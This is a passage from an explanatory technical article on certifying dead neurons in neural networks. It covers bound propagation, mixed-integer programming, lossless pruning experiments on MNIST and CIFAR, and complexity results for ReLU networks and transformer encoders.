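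Starting from a small input set keeps the ranges narrow. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) used a linear method called CROWN on twelve image classifiers with between 1,536 and 286,820 ReLUs. Their input set was a small box around a single image, with each pixel varying by up to a fixed amount. They looked for stable ReLUs, which are always off or always on for inputs in the box. They deleted those always off and merged those always on into a smaller number.

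The reduced networks were 10.6 times smaller on average and gave exactly the same outputs for every image in the box. The largest network shrank from 286,820 ReLUs to about 7,200 in 3.5 seconds. In a fully connected network with six layers of 256 units, 992 of the 1,536 ReLUs remained on average. A more careful variant of CROWN reduced that to 901 but took 3.1 seconds instead of 0.14.

These figures combine units that are always off with units that are always on, so they are not counts of dead units. They also hold only for inputs near one image. A unit that is dead over a box around a photograph of a ship may fire on a photograph of a horse, so the method cannot show that the unit can be deleted permanently. Zhong and colleagues build a new smaller network for each image and use it only to check that image faster.

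These methods handle some transformer operations, such as the products inside attention, less well than they handle ReLUs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) mentions several published methods for proving properties of transformers and notes that all of them are incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove something true.

### Maximising the pre-activation exactly

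An exact method finds the true maximum instead of a bound above it. For ReLU networks, the standard tool is mixed-integer linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

Each ReLU gets a switch s that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Its output is h, and a second variable k holds the size of the pre-activation when it is negative:

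h − k = weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs + bias

0 ≤ h ≤ H × s

0 ≤ k ≤ K × (1 − s)

H and K are upper bounds on h and k, which interval propagation can supply. If s is 1, k must be zero, so h equals the pre-activation. If s is 0, h must be zero and the pre-activation is −k. Together, these constraints describe exactly what the network computes. The program then maximises the pre-activation of one chosen unit over all inputs in X. If the maximum is zero or lower, researchers call the unit stably inactive, which is the same as dead over X.

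In the small network with c = −2.2, there are two switches and four on-off patterns, and each pattern leaves an ordinary linear program:

| h₁ | h₂ | Largest z |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | −0.2 |
| Off | On | −0.2 |
| On | Off | −1.2 |
| Off | Off | −2.2 |

No pattern gives a positive value, so the neuron is dead, which neither of the two bounds could prove. With 50 switches there would be about 10¹⁵ patterns. To avoid checking each one, a solver lets some switches take values between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose answer is an upper bound for many patterns at once. If that bound is zero or lower, the solver can discard all those patterns.

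The proof depends on the solver being correct. Solvers and neural networks both round their numbers, and 16-bit arithmetic keeps only about three significant digits. A calculated maximum of −0.0001 is therefore weak evidence that the neuron never fires on real hardware, while a maximum of −0.2 leaves more room for error. The same caution applies to a certificate based on the weights alone.

### Removing units without changing the output

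Deleting a stably inactive unit does not change the network's output on any input in X. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used mixed-integer programs to find such units in classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits. The networks had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and two hidden layers of equal width. X contained every image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, including images that look like noise.

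They trained 31 networks for each setting. Some runs included an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the quantity that training minimises. The table gives averages.

| Units per hidden layer | L1 penalty | Accuracy | Units removed, first layer | Units removed, second layer | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | 96.68% | 0 | 0 | 28 seconds |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 29 seconds |
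| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% | 5.7 | 5.1 | 28 seconds |
| 50 | None | 97.62% | 0 | 0 | 112 seconds |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81% | 7.6 | 7.5 | 106 seconds |
| 50 | 0.001 | 96.05% | 16.9 | 12.5 | 103 seconds |
| 100 | None | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 385 seconds |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 | 456 seconds |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 | 421 seconds |

Without the L1 penalty, the method removed nothing. In the first layer, this is because a unit's largest pre-activation over all such images is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights. An image reaches this maximum if it is white where the weights are positive and black everywhere else. Almost any unit with ordinary weights can fire on this image, though it may look nothing like a digit. The penalty made the affected units' weights orders of magnitude smaller than their biases, so even this image could not make them fire. A neuron behind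 layer normalisation can be certified from its weights under the same condition.

A light penalty improved accuracy at every width and made units removable, so the smaller network was no worse than the one trained without a penalty. The time roughly quadrupled each time the width doubled, and most of it was spent on the second layer.

A year later, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced the separate program for each unit with a single one for the whole network. It relies on the fact that one input is enough to show that a unit is not stable. The procedure has four steps:

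1. Run the training images through the network and set aside every unit that was on for some images and off for others.
2. Search for an input that puts as many of the remaining units as possible into a state they have not yet shown.
3. Set aside the units that this input has settled and search again.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no input can put any remaining unit into a new state. All of those units are then stable.

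For two layers of 100 units, this took three to four seconds. The median speed-up over the earlier method was 77 times for two layers of 100 units, 153 times for two layers of 200 and 193 times for two layers of 400. The researchers enlarged the MNIST networks until most runs failed to finish within three hours, reaching five layers of 100 units and two layers of 800. In large enough MNIST networks, they could remove about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections with no loss of accuracy compared with training without the penalty.

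They also narrowed the input set by requiring an image's pixel values to add up to between 15 and 320, the range they had observed in the data, instead of between 0 and 784. The solver was then faster in about 70% of the cases that finished, and typical running time fell by about 18%.

Two layers of 800 units have 1,600 units in total, while a single layer of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 36,864. Besides size, another obstacle is that the method, like concolic testing, relies on the network being piecewise linear. Layer normalisation and attention are not piecewise linear, so the same program cannot describe a transformer without approximations.

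### Removing units that were merely silent

Serra and colleagues also tested a shortcut that does scale. They ran only the first step of the procedure and treated every unit that stayed on or stayed off for all the training images as stable, without proof. This flagged 32% of the units in the MNIST classifiers, 41% in classifiers for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 42% in classifiers for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes).

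On the test images, only about 1.2% of the flagged units in the MNIST and CIFAR-100 classifiers and 0.6% in the CIFAR-10 classifiers were not stable.

That is a low error rate for an engineer who expects only more images of the same kind. But the test images come from the same sources as the training images, so the check can reveal only units that fire on such images. It does not measure how many of the flagged units would fire on a rotated digit, a photograph or noise, all of which the exact method covers. The difference can apparently be large, because the exact method found practically nothing to remove in the networks without a penalty.

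Deleting the smallest weights, another common shortcut, also fails to find the same units. Some connections that the exact method could delete without any effect had such large weights that pruning by size would have reached them only after removing about 99% of the network's connections. A unit can have large weights and still be dead if its bias outweighs anything the inputs can add.

### How the difficulty grows with depth

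The running times above depend on the solver and on the networks tested. Complexity theory describes how difficult the question is to answer for the hardest networks of a given size, whatever method is used.

It is easy to check whether any input can make a first-layer unit fire. If linear inequalities describe the input set, as they do for a box, finding the unit's largest pre-activation is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

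Whether a deeper unit can fire is harder to decide because its input depends on which earlier ReLUs are on. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that deciding whether some allowed input leads to an allowed output is NP-complete, repairing errors in earlier proofs. This problem includes the question of whether a unit can fire. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. For a unit that can fire, such a proof is an on-off pattern of the earlier ReLUs that lets the unit fire, because once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program. If the number of earlier ReLUs has a fixed limit, a program can try every pattern in polynomial time.

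They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP.

An input that makes a unit fire proves that the unit is not dead. Questions whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly, as this one does, form the class coNP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a second-layer unit is dead is coNP-hard for any input set that contains a ball, however small.

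Their proof turns a problem about graphs into a neuron. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and in this problem each edge has a positive or negative weight. The question is whether the points can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The neuron gets one input x per point, and its pre-activation is

z = sum over edges (i, j) of weight(i, j) × |x_i − x_j|

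Two first-layer ReLUs compute each absolute value, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). If the inputs are 1 for the points in one group and 0 for the others, z is the total weight of the edges between the two groups.

Suppose a graph has three points A, B and C, with a weight of 3 on edge A–B and −2 on each of the other two edges. Separating A from B and C cuts edges A–B and A–C, whose weights total 1, so the neuron fires on the input (1, 0, 0). If both negative weights are −4 instead, every split has a negative total, and the neuron is dead for all inputs. Three points have only three splits to check, but 100 points have about 6 × 10²⁹. A fast general test for dead second-layer neurons would solve every such graph problem fast.

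A smaller input set does not help in this construction. Multiplying an input by 0.001 multiplies z by 0.001 and leaves its sign unchanged, so a neuron that fires anywhere also fires very close to zero. Changing the biases can move this behaviour from zero to any chosen point. Every ReLU in the network switches exactly at that point, unlike in the networks Zhong and colleagues tested, where most ReLUs did not switch anywhere in the box.

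Hardness results concern the hardest networks of a given size. Unless P equals NP, no method runs in polynomial time on every network. A solver can still handle a particular trained network in a few seconds, as the MNIST experiments show.

### Running-time limits and the refuted hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also give a more precise limit for a different question, which is whether a layer is injective. A layer is injective if two different inputs never produce the same output. They showed that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can decide this in time that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of units and inputs. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in n.

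The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, with a proof in the proof checker Lean. The precise limit for injectivity relied on the hypothesis, so it is now unsupported. The coNP-hardness of the question about dead units and the NP-completeness result of Sälzer and Lange do not depend on the hypothesis. Whether P equals NP remains open.

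OpenAI's new algorithms do not make certificates easier to calculate in practice. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Whole transformers

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens instead of a vector, and the sequence can be of any length. Sälzer and colleagues define a transformer encoder as a stack of attention and feedforward layers, and study whether some sequence makes it accept, meaning that a value it computes at the last token reaches a set level. A neuron's pre-activation at the last token is such a value, so whether the neuron can fire is a question of the same form.

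The answer depends on what the mathematical model of the encoder allows:

| Kind of encoder | Can a program always decide? |
|---|---|
| Exact numbers, any input length | No |
| Precision that grows slowly with the input length | No |
| Fixed number of bits per value, any input length | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |
| Any of these, with a limit on the input length | Yes, by checking every sequence up to the limit |

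"No" in the first two rows means the problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every encoder, however long it runs. The proof encodes a tiling puzzle in which tiles must fill a growing triangular area and neighbouring tiles must match. The encoder accepts a sequence only if it represents a correct tiling, and no program can decide in general whether such a tiling exists.

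Real models use a fixed number of bits per value, so they fall in the third row. NEXPTIME is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, and some questions in it provably take more than polynomial time to answer. So this obstacle, unlike NP-hardness, would remain even if P equalled NP.

The encoders in these proofs are mathematical constructions whose attention differs from a language model's. In most of the proofs, each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas a language model spreads its attention over all earlier ones. The hardness proof in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2026) is closer to language models because it works when tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. Its transformers accept a sequence if a weighted sum at the last token is positive, which is the same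 condition under which a neuron fires. Their attention is still simplified, since each position copies from exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one sequence is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

The proof builds small transformers that can count extremely far. Such a transformer accepts a sequence only if it contains numbered cells in the right order and the count is complete. The length of the shortest accepted sequence can be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer, at least about 2^(2^N) for a transformer whose size grows only moderately with N. A neuron built this way would not fire on any text that anyone could store, but it would not be dead if sequences of unlimited length were allowed.

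A language model with a fixed context window belongs in the last row of the table. OPT's window is 2,048 tokens, so a program could in principle decide whether a given neuron is dead by checking every possible input. It would have to check more than 10^9,600 sequences, which no computer could finish.

A proof that a neuron is dead may also depend on a limit on text length. A neuron that is dead over all sequences of 2,048 tokens may fire on a longer one. Developers can extend a model's context window when position is encoded in the attention weights, and a proof that relied on the old limit then no longer covers the model, even if no weight has changed. The certificate from the weights alone and the first-block bound for models like Llama avoid this problem because neither uses the length of the text.
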